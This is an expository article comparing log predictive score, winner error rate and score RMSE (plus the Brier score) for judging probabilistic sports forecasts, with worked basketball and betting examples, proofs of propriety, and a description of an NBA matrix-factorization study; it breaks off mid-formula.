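# Log Predictive Probability, Winner Error Rate and Score RMSE as Measures of Probabilistic Forecasts

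## What the three measures ask of a forecast

A probabilistic forecast states how likely each possible result of an event is. Examples include a 70% chance of rain, a bookmaker's odds on a football match, and the results of a statistician's repeated simulations of an election. There are three common ways to judge a forecast of a contest after it is over. The log score is based on the probability the forecast gave to the actual result. The winner error rate is the share of contests in which the forecast picked the wrong winner. The third measures how far the predicted score was from the actual one, usually as a root-mean-square error (RMSE).

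These measures often agree, since a forecaster who knows more about the teams tends to do better on all of them. They can also rank the same forecasters differently on the same games, and then it matters which parts of the forecast each measure uses. The theory of scoring rules predates most of its uses in sport. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to 1950, when the meteorologist Glenn Brier looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. They credit the log score to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

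### One basketball game

*Incorporating Side Information in Probabilistic Matrix Factorization with Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Dahl and Murray, 2010) uses all three measures on professional basketball in the United States. Its models use a bivariate Gaussian, a two-dimensional bell curve, for the pair of final scores. A team in that league tends to score about 100 points, with a standard deviation of about ten. The correlation between the two teams' scores was around 0.4, so when one team scores a lot, the other tends to as well.

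In an invented game, a forecast of that form has a mean of 104 points for the home team and 98 for the away team, a standard deviation of 10 for each, and a correlation of 0.4 between the two scores. The home team wins 112–95.

The predicted winner comes from the forecast margin, which has a mean of 6 points and a standard deviation of √(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.4 × 10 × 10) = √120, or about 10.95. A bell curve with this mean and standard deviation has 70.8% of its probability above zero, so the home team is the favourite. The home team won, so the game does not count as an error.

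For the score error, only the two means matter. The home team scored 8 more than its mean and the away team 3 fewer, so the squared error is 8² + 3² = 73, and its square root, 8.54 points, is the straight-line distance between the predicted and actual results on a chart with one team's score on each axis. (An analyst who averaged the two squared errors instead of adding them would report 6.04 for the same game, so it pays to check which convention a study follows.)

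The log score needs the height of the bell curve at the actual result. With errors of z₁ = 0.8 and z₂ = −0.3 standard deviations, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the logarithm of that height is

ln p = −ln(2π) − ln(σ²√(1 − ρ²)) − ½ (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − ρ²)

which comes to −1.838 − 4.518 − 0.549 = −6.905. The correlation does real work here. Had the away team scored 101 instead of 95, the squared error would still be 73, but the log score would rise to −6.68, because a positive correlation puts more probability on both teams running above their means together.

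The measures are averages of these quantities over n games. In the formulas below, yᵢ is the result of game i, and pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability or density the forecast gave that result. The home and away scores are hᵢ and aᵢ, and their predicted values are ĥᵢ and âᵢ.

| Measure | Formula | Unit | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | (1/n) Σ ln pᵢ(yᵢ) | nats | higher |
| Winner error rate | games the favoured side did not win ÷ n | share of games | lower |
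| Score RMSE | √[(1/n) Σ ((hᵢ − ĥᵢ)² + (aᵢ − âᵢ)²)] | points | lower |

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Many authors instead report log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

### Probabilities and densities

The −6.905 can't be compared directly with the 70.8% chance that the forecast gave to the actual winner, because the 70.8% is a probability and the −6.905 comes from a probability density, the height of the bell curve. A density is probability per unit of whatever is on the axes, here per square point. At 112–95 it is about 0.0010. Scores are whole numbers, so we can treat each possible result as a square one point wide and one point high. The forecast's probability of exactly 112–95 is then roughly 0.0010 × 1 × 1, or one in a thousand, which is respectable when hundreds of final scores are plausible.

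A density depends on the units. Measuring the same scores in tens of points makes the density at the result a hundred times larger, about 0.10, and raises the log score from −6.90 to −2.30 without changing the forecast. Densities can also exceed one, so a log score can be positive. For example, if a bell curve for a candidate's vote share has a standard deviation of two percentage points and shares are written as fractions, its peak has a height of about 20 and a log of +2.99. The log of the peak falls to −1.61 when shares are written in percent.

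The choice of outcome affects the log score just as much. For the same game, the same basketball forecast scores −6.90 on the pair of scores, −3.82 on the margin alone, and ln 0.708 = −0.35 on the winner. A log score therefore means little in isolation, and we can't usefully compare the −7.6 that is typical for pairs of basketball scores with a −0.6 for winners. The difference between two forecasts' log scores is meaningful when both are for the same outcome in the same units, because a change of units adds the same constant to both scores.

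Forecasters must also be scored on the same events. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the standard review of the subject, warn that when the events differ, comparing scores confuses skill with how predictable the events were. They also describe a problem with scoring densities on outcomes that can only take certain values. A forecaster who knows that basketball scores are whole numbers could put narrow spikes at the whole numbers and almost no density between them, and get a very high log score without knowing anything else about basketball. They report that this problem came up in a forecasting competition in Southampton in 2005. It goes away if everyone must give probabilities for the whole numbers, and it hardly arises when everyone uses a smooth bell curve.

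### Which scores reward honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes the home team has a 70% chance of winning and must decide what probability, r, to announce. Her expected log score is 0.7 ln r + 0.3 ln(1 − r), which is highest when r is 0.7, the probability she believes. Announcing 0.7 gives −0.611, while a bolder 0.9 gives −0.765 and a more cautious 0.5 gives −0.693.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probabilities q and reports the probabilities p. A score is called proper if, when outcomes occur with probabilities q, no report p does better on average than q itself. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse on average. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with first stating the idea clearly, in 1956.

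For the log score the proof is short. It uses the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = p(y)/q(y) for each result y that the forecaster thinks possible, and average with the weights q(y):

Σ q(y) ln p(y) − Σ q(y) ln q(y) = Σ q(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)] ≤ Σ q(y)[p(y)/q(y) − 1] = Σ p(y) − 1 ≤ 0

The left side is the expected score of the report minus the expected score of the honest belief, so the report can never have the higher expected score, and the two are equal only if p(y) = q(y) for every y. For densities, integrals replace the sums. The shortfall is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Lindgren (2026) uses to prove the result in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*.

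Taking the logarithm removes an incentive to exaggerate. If the score were simply the probability given to what happened, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely and announced a probability r would expect to score 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r. The expected score would be 0.58 for announcing 70% and 0.70 for announcing certainty. Gneiting and Raftery call this rule the linear score and show that it is improper for densities as well, despite its intuitive appeal.

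The winner error rate is proper but not strictly proper. If the forecaster believes the home team has a 70% chance of winning, any announcement above 50% names the home team and has a 30% chance of being wrong, while any announcement below 50% has a 70% chance of being wrong. She has no reason to lie about the favourite, but she also has no reason to report her exact probability, because 51% and 99% get the same error rate in every game. Under the log score, if the home team loses, a forecast of 51% scores −0.71 and a forecast of 99% scores −4.61.

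Squared error is also proper but not strictly proper. If the actual result has mean μ and variance σ², the expected squared error of a prediction m is σ² + (μ − m)². The forecaster can change only the second term, which is zero when m equals μ, so the mean is the best prediction. Taking the square root of the average doesn't change the ranking. But squared error doesn't depend on the spread of the forecast. In the invented game, shrinking both standard deviations from 10 points to 3 leaves the squared error at 73 but lowers the log score from −6.90 to −10.05, because the result is now far out in the tail. Widening them to 20 gives a log score of −7.88, because the distribution covers the result comfortably but spreads its probability over many scores that did not occur. All three versions pick the home team and have the same RMSE.

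The best single-number prediction is the mean under squared error, but the median under absolute error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) shows what can go wrong when nobody specifies which one is wanted. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared a statistician, who knew the process and always gave the true mean, with an optimist who always predicted 5 and a pessimist who always predicted 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist, who had no skill, had the lowest average absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. Most days' prices were far below the mean, so his constant prediction suited a measure that targets the median. Basketball scores roughly follow a bell curve, so their mean and median nearly coincide and the risk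 of this problem is small. It is larger for outcomes with a long tail.

### The Brier score and calibration

Many studies report the Brier score alongside the log score or in place of it. For an event with two possible results, it is the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecast of 70.8% scored 0.085 when the home team won and would have scored 0.501 if it had lost. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. Like the log score, the Brier score is strictly proper. Versions for more than two outcomes add up the squared differences over all of them. Some authors then halve the total, so published figures can differ by a factor of two.

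With three outcomes, the log score and the Brier score can disagree about which forecast is better. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary football match in which Brazil beat Ghana. One forecaster had given 50% to a Brazil win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss. Another had given 55%, 45% and 0%. The log score ranks the second forecaster higher, at −0.60 against −0.69, because she put more probability on what happened. The Brier score (in its halved form, where lower is better) ranks the first higher, at 0.19 against 0.20, because it also penalizes the second for putting all her remaining 45% on the draw. MacKay finds it rather unfair that the split between two outcomes that did not happen should affect the score. The log score depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred, and with three or more outcomes it is essentially the only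 proper score that does.

It is debatable whether a score should ignore probability placed near the outcome, as the log score does. Gneiting and Raftery note that atmospheric scientists have wanted a score that gives credit for it. Someone who put most of his probability on 111–95 when the result was 112–95 has arguably done something right, but the log score counts only the probability he gave to 112–95 itself. The log score also penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, and no later success can repair her average. Her Brier score for a two-way event is 1, which is bad, but later forecasts can still improve her average.

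Both scores respond to calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In Lindgren's example, a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she said 70%, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Calibration is valuable but can be easy to achieve. Suppose home teams win 60% of games in some league. A forecaster who says 60% before every game is perfectly calibrated, even though she cannot tell a strong team from a weak one. Her Brier score is 0.24. Another forecaster sorts the games into two equal groups and says 80% for one and 40% for the other, and the home teams win at those rates. He is also calibrated, but his Brier score is 0.20. Statisticians call this improvement of 0.04 resolution, which measures how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones.

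If he exaggerates and says 100% and 20% for the same two groups, poor calibration adds a penalty of 0.04. That brings him back to 0.24, the same as the forecaster who made no distinctions. His winner error rate stays the same because he still picks the same winners.

### From betting odds to probabilities

Bookmakers are the usual benchmark for sports forecasts, but they publish odds rather than probabilities. Suppose a bookmaker offers decimal odds of 1.40 on the home team and 3.00 on the away team, so that a winning $1 bet returns $1.40 or $3.00, including the stake. The reciprocals of these odds are 1/1.40 = 71.4% and 1/3.00 = 33.3%, which sum to 104.8%. The excess over 100% is the bookmaker's margin. The simplest way to remove it is to divide each reciprocal by the sum, which gives implied probabilities of 68.2% and 31.8%.

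This assumes that the margin falls evenly on both sides, which it probably does not. Bettors and researchers have long known of a favourite-longshot bias, which means that probabilities obtained by simple division tend to be too low for favourites and too high for outsiders. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) fits a model that raises the inverted odds to a power. The fitted exponents for five bookmakers ranged from 1.06 to 1.15, and an exponent above 1.0 indicates this bias. With an exponent of 1.10, and rescaling so that the total is one, the home team's probability in the example rises from 68.2% to 69.8%. If it wins, the bookmaker's log score improves from −0.383 to −0.359. The change is small, but competing forecasts often differ by only a few hundredths of a nat, so the conversion method can determine whether a forecast beats the bookmaker. It cannot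 affect the winner error rate here, since the favourite is the same either way.

### What a difference in log score is worth

Betting also gives the log score a concrete meaning. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, asked how much a gambler with better information than the market should stake if he bets repeatedly and reinvests his winnings. Staking everything each time maximises his expected wealth but almost certainly ruins him eventually. Kelly's answer was to stake the fraction of wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. On an even-money bet that the gambler wins with probability p, that fraction is 2p − 1, so a gambler with a 70% chance of winning stakes 40% of his wealth.

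When the odds contain no margin, the gambler following this rule ignores them and divides his whole wealth among the possible outcomes in proportion to his own probabilities. Bets on opposite sides partly cancel, so in effect he holds some money back. If he gave probability p to the outcome that occurs, and the bookmaker's odds implied probability b, his wealth is multiplied by p/b. The logarithm of that is ln p − ln b, which is his log score minus the bookmaker's.

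If the gambler bets using the forecast of 70.8% against a bookmaker whose margin-free odds imply 68.2%, he multiplies his wealth by 1.038 when the home team wins and by 0.918 when it loses. If 70.8% is the true chance, his expected gain is 0.0016 nats a game, which is tiny for one game but would compound to about a fivefold increase over a thousand such games. A steady lead of 0.01 nats a game would multiply his wealth by e, about 2.7, in a hundred games. The same interpretation applies to densities if one imagines a bookmaker who takes bets on every exact final score.

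Real bookmakers keep a margin, which cancels small advantages. At the actual price of 1.40, the gambler's expected return on a dollar staked on the home team is 0.708 × 1.40 = 99 cents, and on the away team it is 88 cents. Both returns are below a dollar, so under Kelly's rule he should not bet. His forecast may well be better than the bookmaker's, and a long run of log scores would show it, but he cannot make money from it at those prices.

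The rule is also risky for anyone who misjudges his own edge. MacKay points out that the expected gain drops quickly once the stake is too large, and that bettors commonly stake only a fixed fraction of what the formula recommends. Kelly was clear that the logarithm arises because the gambler reinvests his winnings, and has nothing to do with how much people value money. He imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, and the difference between his log score and the bookmaker's will not tell him how much he can expect to win.

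## How a forecast can gain on one measure and lose on another

Any error in a probability hurts a gambler who bets by Kelly's rule, but someone who only wants to know who will win needs only to know which side of 50% the probability is on. This difference explains many disagreements between the measures. The examples below use invented forecasters so that we can fix the true chances and change one thing at a time. Their log scores are expected values, the averages that a forecaster would approach over a long run of similar games.

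### Overconfidence and close games

Suppose the favourite in every game has a 70% chance of winning. As in the previous section, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected log predictive probability of −0.611 per game, and a coin flip has −0.693. Another forecaster names the same favourites but says 95%, so his expected score is 0.7 ln 0.95 + 0.3 ln 0.05 = −0.935. His error rate is still 30%, the same as the first forecaster's. His score is lower because he loses 3.00 nats on each upset, where a forecast of 70% would lose 1.20. Any forecast above about 86% would score worse than the coin flip.

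A forecaster who picks more winners can still have a worse log score if he is overconfident. A third forecaster picks 60% of winners correctly in her games and gives each pick a 60% probability, for a log score of −0.673. Her error rate is ten percentage points higher than that of the man who says 95%, but her log score is better by 0.26 nats a game.

In close games, the error rate can change a lot while the log score hardly moves. If the home team has a 55% chance of winning and a forecaster lowers her probability of a home win from 51% to 49%, she switches her pick to the away team. Her expected error rate in such games rises from 45% to 55%, but her expected log score falls by only 0.004 nats, from −0.691 to −0.695.

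A routine revision of a model can improve its log score while raising its winner error rate. Suppose that in a season of 1,000 games, the home team's true chance of winning is 55% in 200 games, and the favourite's is 70% in the other 800. A forecaster's old model gave these teams 51% and 75%, and his revised model gives them 49% and 70%. He now picks the away team in the 200 games, so he can expect 20 more wrong picks, which raises his winner error rate by two percentage points. His expected log score still improves by 0.004 nats a game, because the gain from better calibration in the 800 games outweighs the small loss in the 200.

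### Wrong spreads and wrong totals

A forecaster who predicts the margin can get its spread wrong without changing a single pick. Suppose actual margins scatter around his predicted margin with a standard deviation σ of 12 points, and he states a standard deviation of s. His RMSE for the margin is 12 points whatever he states. His expected log score is −½ ln(2π) − ln s − σ²/(2s²), which is highest when s equals σ, and the loss from stating anything else is

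ln(s/σ) + σ²/(2s²) − ½

If the true standard deviation is 12 points, stating 6 lowers the log predictive probability by an average of 0.81 nats a game, and stating 24 lowers it by 0.32. Halving the spread is the worse mistake because the squared errors then average four times the variance the forecaster stated.

These losses are large compared with the log score gained by predicting margins more accurately. Another forecaster whose predicted margins missed by 27 points, and who stated a spread of 27 points, would have about the same log score as the forecaster who misses by 12 and states a spread of 6.

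Stating the wrong standard deviation lowers the log score much less if we score only the winner. With a predicted margin of 6 points and a true standard deviation of 12, the favourite wins 69% of the time. A forecast with a standard deviation of 6 would give the favourite an 84% chance, and one with a standard deviation of 24 would give it 60%. These errors lower the log score for winners by an average of 0.070 and 0.018 nats, less than a tenth of the loss when we score the margin.

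Errors in the predicted scores can also leave the predicted winner unchanged. In the basketball example of the previous section, each team's score had a standard deviation of 10 points. If a forecaster sets both teams' means 8 points too high, the predicted margin and every probability of winning stay the same, but over many such games his RMSE rises from √200 = 14.1 points to √(200 + 128) = 18.1. If he sets the home team 8 points too low and the away team 8 too high, the RMSE is again 18.1, but the predicted margin is off by 16 points, so a forecast of a 104–98 home win becomes a forecast of a 106–96 away win.

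### The log score of a Gaussian forecast

RMSE penalizes those two mistakes equally, but the log score does not. We can see why by deriving the previous section's formula with separate standard deviations, s₁ for the home score and s₂ for the away score, and correlation ρ.

Start with two independent standard bell curves, u and v, whose joint density is (1/2π) exp(−(u² + v²)/2). Let the home team's error be e₁ = s₁u and the away team's error be e₂ = s₂(ρu + √(1 − ρ²) v). These errors have the required standard deviations and correlation. A unit square on the chart of u and v becomes a parallelogram with an area of s₁s₂√(1 − ρ²) square points, so the density shrinks by that factor. Now write z₁ = e₁/s₁ and z₂ = e₂/s₂. Solving for u and v gives u = z₁ and v = (z₂ − ρz₁)/√(1 − ρ²), and adding their squares and taking logarithms gives

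ln p = −ln(2π) − ln(s₁s₂√(1 − ρ²)) − ½ (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − ρ²)

The middle term rewards narrow forecasts, and the last term penalizes errors in proportion to how unlikely the forecaster said they were.

If ρ is zero and both standard deviations equal s, the average log score over many games simplifies to −ln(2πs²) − RMSE²/(2s²). When every forecaster uses the same s in every game, ranking them by log score is therefore the same as ranking them by RMSE. Krüger and Ziegel (2019), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, mention this link as one motivation for using squared error, which is what the log loss of a Gaussian forecast reduces to when the variance is known. The rankings also coincide if each forecaster uses a fixed s that matches the size of his own errors, so that 2s² = RMSE². The average is then −ln(2πs²) − 1, which gets worse as the errors grow.

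Correlation breaks the link even when everyone states the same spread. Let t be the error in the total score and d the error in the margin. The sum of squared errors is (t² + d²)/2, which weights the two equally. With equal standard deviations, the last term of the log score becomes

−t²/(4s²(1 + ρ)) − d²/(4s²(1 − ρ))

With a correlation of 0.4, an error in the margin lowers the log score 7/3 times as much as an error of the same size in the total. This is reasonable because totals vary more than margins when the two teams' scores rise and fall together. Forecasting both teams 8 points too high lowers the log score by 0.46 nats, while forecasting one 8 too high and the other 8 too low lowers it by 1.07. A forecaster who is 8 points too high on both teams has a log score 0.14 nats better than one who is 6 too high on the home team and 6 too low on the away team, although the first forecaster's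 RMSE is worse (18.1 points against 16.5).

Varying the spread from game to game has a similar effect. An error of 10 points adds 2.25 times as much to the log loss in a game with a stated spread of 8 as in one with a stated spread of 12, while RMSE counts the two errors equally.

### A price for every threshold

For forecasts of the winner alone, one formula connects the log score with the winner error rate. Suppose a ticket costs c dollars and pays $1 if the home team wins. A forecaster who gives the home team probability p buys the ticket if p is above c. Compared with someone who knew the result in advance, she is c dollars worse off if she buys and the home team loses, 1 − c dollars worse off if she declines and the home team wins, and no worse off otherwise. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) calls this loss an elementary score.

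The loss at a given price depends only on whether p is above or below it. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this to estimate proper scores from yes-or-no answers about whether the probability is above a threshold, without needing the probabilities themselves.

Now add up her losses over tickets at every price from 0 to 1, and give the price c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)). If the home team wins, she has lost money on the tickets she declined, those priced above p:

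∫ₚ¹ (1 − c)/(c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ₚ¹ dc/c = −ln p

If it loses, her loss on the tickets she bought is the integral of c/(c(1 − c)) from 0 to p, which is −ln(1 − p). In both cases the total equals her log loss. Other weights produce the other scores.

| Measure | Weight on the ticket priced c |
|---|---|
| Log loss | 1/(c(1 − c)) |
| Brier score | 2 at every price |
| Winner error rate | everything on c = ½, where a wrong decision costs 50 cents and counts double |

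Nearly every proper score for a two-way event is a weighted sum of this kind. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) credits the original result to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and the general version to Mark Schervish in 1989.

The numbers for overconfidence and close games follow from the ticket decisions. When the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% and one who says 95% make different decisions only on tickets priced between 70 and 95 cents. Those tickets are worth 70 cents, and the overconfident forecaster buys them all, overpaying by up to 25 cents. The weight rises from about 5 to 21 across that range. Both forecasters buy the 50-cent ticket, so their error rates are the same. In the close game, moving from 51% to 49% changes only the decisions on tickets priced between 49 and 51 cents. The forecaster gives up about 5 cents on each. The range is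 2 cents wide and the weight is about 4, so the loss is about 0.05 × 0.02 × 4 = 0.004 nats. The 50-cent ticket is in that range, so the error rate includes the full effect of switching the predicted winner.

The winner error rate is therefore a sensible measure only if someone faces a decision at even odds. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, make this complaint about machine learning, where "accuracy" means one minus the error rate. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. More than half of the papers at two of the conferences reported accuracy, while fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss.

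The log score may have the opposite problem. It spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds, so prices between 1 and 10 cents together get about three times as much weight as prices between 40 and 60 cents. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that the total weight is infinite, because the weight grows without limit near 0 and 1. The economist Reinhard Selten thought this unacceptable because it makes a mistaken probability of zero "an unforgivable sin".

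*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example from forecasts of whether a solar flare above a certain strength would occur the next day. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) and a slightly better error rate (27.3% against 27.5%), but its log loss was infinite, against Dublin's 0.587. A user who never acts on probabilities near 0 or 1 could still reasonably choose the Korean forecasts.

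In 2017, Assel and colleagues raised a related objection to using the Brier score for clinical decisions. For a decision such as whether to take a biopsy, the only thresholds that matter may lie between 5% and 20%, but the Brier score averages over all thresholds, including many that no clinician would use. Flores and colleagues respond with versions of the Brier score and log loss that add up losses only over a chosen range of thresholds. A sports analyst could do the same for the range of odds that bookmakers offer.

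Ehm and colleagues suggest plotting each forecast's average loss at every threshold, in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one forecast's curve is below another's everywhere, it is better on every proper score, and they say it dominates the other. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's solar flare forecasts dominated the Korean ones. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how the score weights the thresholds.

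### When the measures have to agree

One forecaster can be better than another on many measures at once. A forecaster is ideal if she states exactly the probabilities that follow from what she knows. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, consider two ideal forecasters, one of whom knows everything the other knows and more. They prove that the better-informed forecaster has the better expected score under every strictly proper scoring rule, unless the extra information never changes the forecast.

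The proof follows from propriety. Before each game, the better-informed forecaster states the correct probabilities given what she knows, and no other forecast, including her rival's, has a better expected score given that knowledge. Averaging over all games preserves her advantage. The same argument applies to squared error and the winner error rate, although ties are possible there because neither is strictly proper. Suppose home teams win 60% of games, and one forecaster gives them a 60% chance every time. A second forecaster can also distinguish the games where the chance is 65% from an equal number where it is 55%. His log score is better, at −0.668 against −0.673, but both forecasters pick the home team in every game and are wrong 40% of the time.

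*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) tests the theorem on simulated forecasters such as LowInfoLucy and HighInfoHannah. Both the log score and the continuous ranked probability score ranked the ideal forecasters by how much they knew. The continuous ranked probability score adds up Brier scores for whether the outcome falls below each possible value. An improper score gave the best average to PessimisticPenny, who had the same information as HighInfoHannah but misused it.

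Real forecasters rarely meet these conditions. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) shows that if any one of them fails, the ranking depends on the score. The paper deals mostly with predictions of a mean, for which squared error is one of infinitely many suitable measures. Some of the others penalize errors more heavily when values are low, and some when values are high.

One of his examples compares two wrong models of a persistent series. The first predicts that the next value will equal the last one, and the second predicts the average of the last two. The first is better under squared error, and the second is better under more lopsided measures. In another example, one forecaster has the correct model but must estimate its six coefficients from 36 observations, while a rival estimates a simpler, incorrect model with three coefficients. The correct model does better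 under squared error and measures close to it, but worse under more lopsided measures, where its estimation errors outweigh the advantage of being correct.

Patton also finds in real data that the ranking of forecasts can depend on the measure. Under squared error, the US Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts beat those of professional forecasters, which beat those from a survey of consumers. The ranking changes under measures that penalize errors in one direction more heavily than errors in the other.

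Two measures can rank forecasters differently simply because the forecasters have different information, even when neither has made a mistake. Suppose one forecaster has excellent sources on injuries. In 20% of games she learns something decisive and gives her favourite a 99% chance of winning, but in the rest she can say only 55%. Another forecaster studies recent form and gives his favourite 65% in every game. Both are perfectly calibrated. She picks the winner in 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 55% = 63.8% of games and he does so in 65%, so he has the lower error rate. But her log score is better, at −0.562 compared with his −0.647. Her forecasts would suit someone betting at a range of prices, while his would suit someone filling in an office pool, so it would be odd to call either forecaster worse without knowing what the forecasts are for.

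Krüger and Ziegel explain when such a split can occur. They prove that one calibrated forecast dominates another exactly when its probabilities are more spread out, meaning that the average of every convex function of the forecast (one whose graph curves upwards or is straight) is at least as large. Distance from 50% is one such function, and a calibrated forecaster's expected error rate is 50% minus the average distance of her probabilities from 50%. The injury expert's average distance is 13.8 percentage points and her rival's is 15, so he has the lower expected error rate. The log score corresponds to a convex function that rises steeply near 0 and 1, where she has the advantage.

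The theorem also covers cases where neither forecaster knows everything the other does. If an outcome is the sum of four independent and similar random parts, a forecaster who knows two of them dominates one who knows only one of the other two.

### Why two strictly proper scores can disagree

Under a strictly proper score, the true probabilities have the best expected score, but strict propriety doesn't determine how two wrong forecasts rank. Fissler and Ziegel (2018) stress this limit in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* and describe a case in which the order is still clear. When the forecast is a single number, such as the probability of a home win, a forecast that lies between the truth and another forecast normally has the better expected score. If the true chance is 55%, a forecast of 60% has a better expected score than one of 70% under both the log score and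 the Brier score. The two scores can disagree when the forecasts err in opposite directions.

*Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (Navas, 2026) gives an example with three outcomes, which we can read as a home win, an away win and a draw in football. The true chances are 45%, 45% and 10%. One forecaster says 40%, 40% and 20%, and another says 49%, 49% and 2%. Compared with a forecast of the true chances, the first forecaster's expected Brier score (without halving) is worse by 0.0150 and the second's by 0.0096, so the second does better. On the log score, the shortfalls are 0.037 and 0.084 nats, so the first does better.

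Both forecasters split the remaining probability evenly between the two teams, so they differ only about the draw. A ticket on the draw is worth 10 cents. The first forecaster buys overpriced tickets that cost between 10 and 20 cents, and the second turns down bargains that cost between 2 and 10. The Brier score weights all prices equally, so it penalizes the first forecaster more, because those mistakes cover a wider range of prices. The log score penalizes the second forecaster more, because its weight is between 6 and 11 over the first forecaster's range but rises from 11 to 51 as the price falls from 10 cents to 2.

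Waghmare and Ziegel write that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with infinite data, and that this is unavoidable. Fissler and Ziegel want the score chosen before anyone looks at the results, so that nobody can pick one that favours a preferred forecaster. Patton wants survey designers to tell forecasters exactly which score they will use, so that a forecaster with an imperfect model can tune it to that score.

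### Disagreement by chance

All of these results concern expected scores, and in a single season luck can also reorder the forecasters. To judge a lead on the log score, take the difference between the two forecasters' scores in each game, dᵢ = ln pᵢ(A) − ln pᵢ(B). The average of these differences is A's lead, and if the games are independent its standard error is

s_d / √n

where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of games. Dividing the lead by its standard error gives the simplest form of a test that the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, built on it to compare forecasts from models that may be wrong.

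Taking differences game by game matters because an upset lowers both forecasters' scores. Suppose every favourite has a 70% chance of winning, and forecaster A says 70% while forecaster B says 65%. A gains 0.074 nats on B when the favourite wins and loses 0.154 when it doesn't, for an expected lead of 0.0056 nats a game. Over 400 games, the paired standard error of the average lead is 0.0052. An analyst who treated the two averages as unrelated would get 0.024, more than four times as large, and could easily miss a real difference. Even with pairing, A's expected lead is only about one standard error, so B will finish ahead in roughly one 400-game season in seven.

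The formula understates the uncertainty when games are not independent. If a star player is injured for two months and only one forecaster has noticed, the differences in his team's games will tend to favor the same forecaster.

The same method works for the other measures. For RMSE, the analyst compares squared errors game by game and takes the square root only at the end. For the winner error rate, the difference is zero whenever the forecasters pick the same team. If they pick different teams in 40 of 400 games and B is right in 24 of those, B's error rate is two percentage points lower than A's, with a standard error of 1.6 points. In most of those 40 games, A and B will have given nearly the same probabilities, on opposite sides of 50%. B can be right in most of them by luck and so lower his error rate by two points relative to A's, while A's lead on the log score hardly changes.

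## NBA scores from 2002 to 2009: twenty model versions ranked three ways

In a real season nobody knows the true chances, so it is even harder to tell luck from skill. Adams and colleagues ran twenty versions of one model on the same National Basketball Association (NBA) games and published the log score, winner error rate and RMSE of each version for every season from 2002 to 2009. The versions differ only in the information they use about a game and in how many numbers they use to describe a team, so when the measures disagree, there are few possible explanations.

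### Offence and defence as lists of numbers

The model is a form of probabilistic matrix factorization, a method best known for recommending films. A film service makes a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film, fills in the ratings it has, and estimates the rest by describing each customer and film with a few numbers called features. In the basketball version, each row is a team's offence and each column is a team's defence. Each cell holds the points the row's team scores against the column's team, so one game fills two cells.

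If team m's offence has features uₘ₁, uₘ₂ and so on, and team n's defence has features vₙ₁, vₙ₂ and so on, the expected points of m against n are

uₘ₁vₙ₁ + uₘ₂vₙ₂ + … + uₘₖvₙₖ

where K is the number of features. With one feature, an offence of 60 against a defence of 1.7 gives 102 points, and against a better defence of 1.6 it gives 96. A team with an offence of 58 would then score less than this one against every opponent. A second feature allows for match-ups. Suppose one team's offence is (58, 6) and another's is (60, 2). Against a defence of (1.6, 0.5) they can expect 95.8 and 97 points, but against a defence of (1.6, 1.5) they can expect 101.8 and 99, so the order flips. Nobody tells the model what a feature stands for. The fitting procedure finds whatever numbers best reproduce past scores.

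The defence features must be positive. Otherwise, flipping the sign of an offence feature and the matching defence feature would leave every product unchanged, so the fitting problem would have many equivalent solutions.

The two expected scores are the centre of the bivariate Gaussian described earlier. The model also estimates one standard deviation and one correlation, which all games share. In every version, the predictions are therefore about equally uncertain for all games, which largely removes one common reason for the log score and RMSE to disagree.

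### Letting a team change with date and venue

In the plain model, a team's features are the same in November and March, at home and away. The other versions replace each feature with a function of the date, the venue or both, and use a Gaussian process to keep that function smooth. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. The modeller specifies how strongly the curve's values at two points should be correlated, and the data do the rest. A standard choice for two dates is

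correlation = exp(−½ (gap/ℓ)²)

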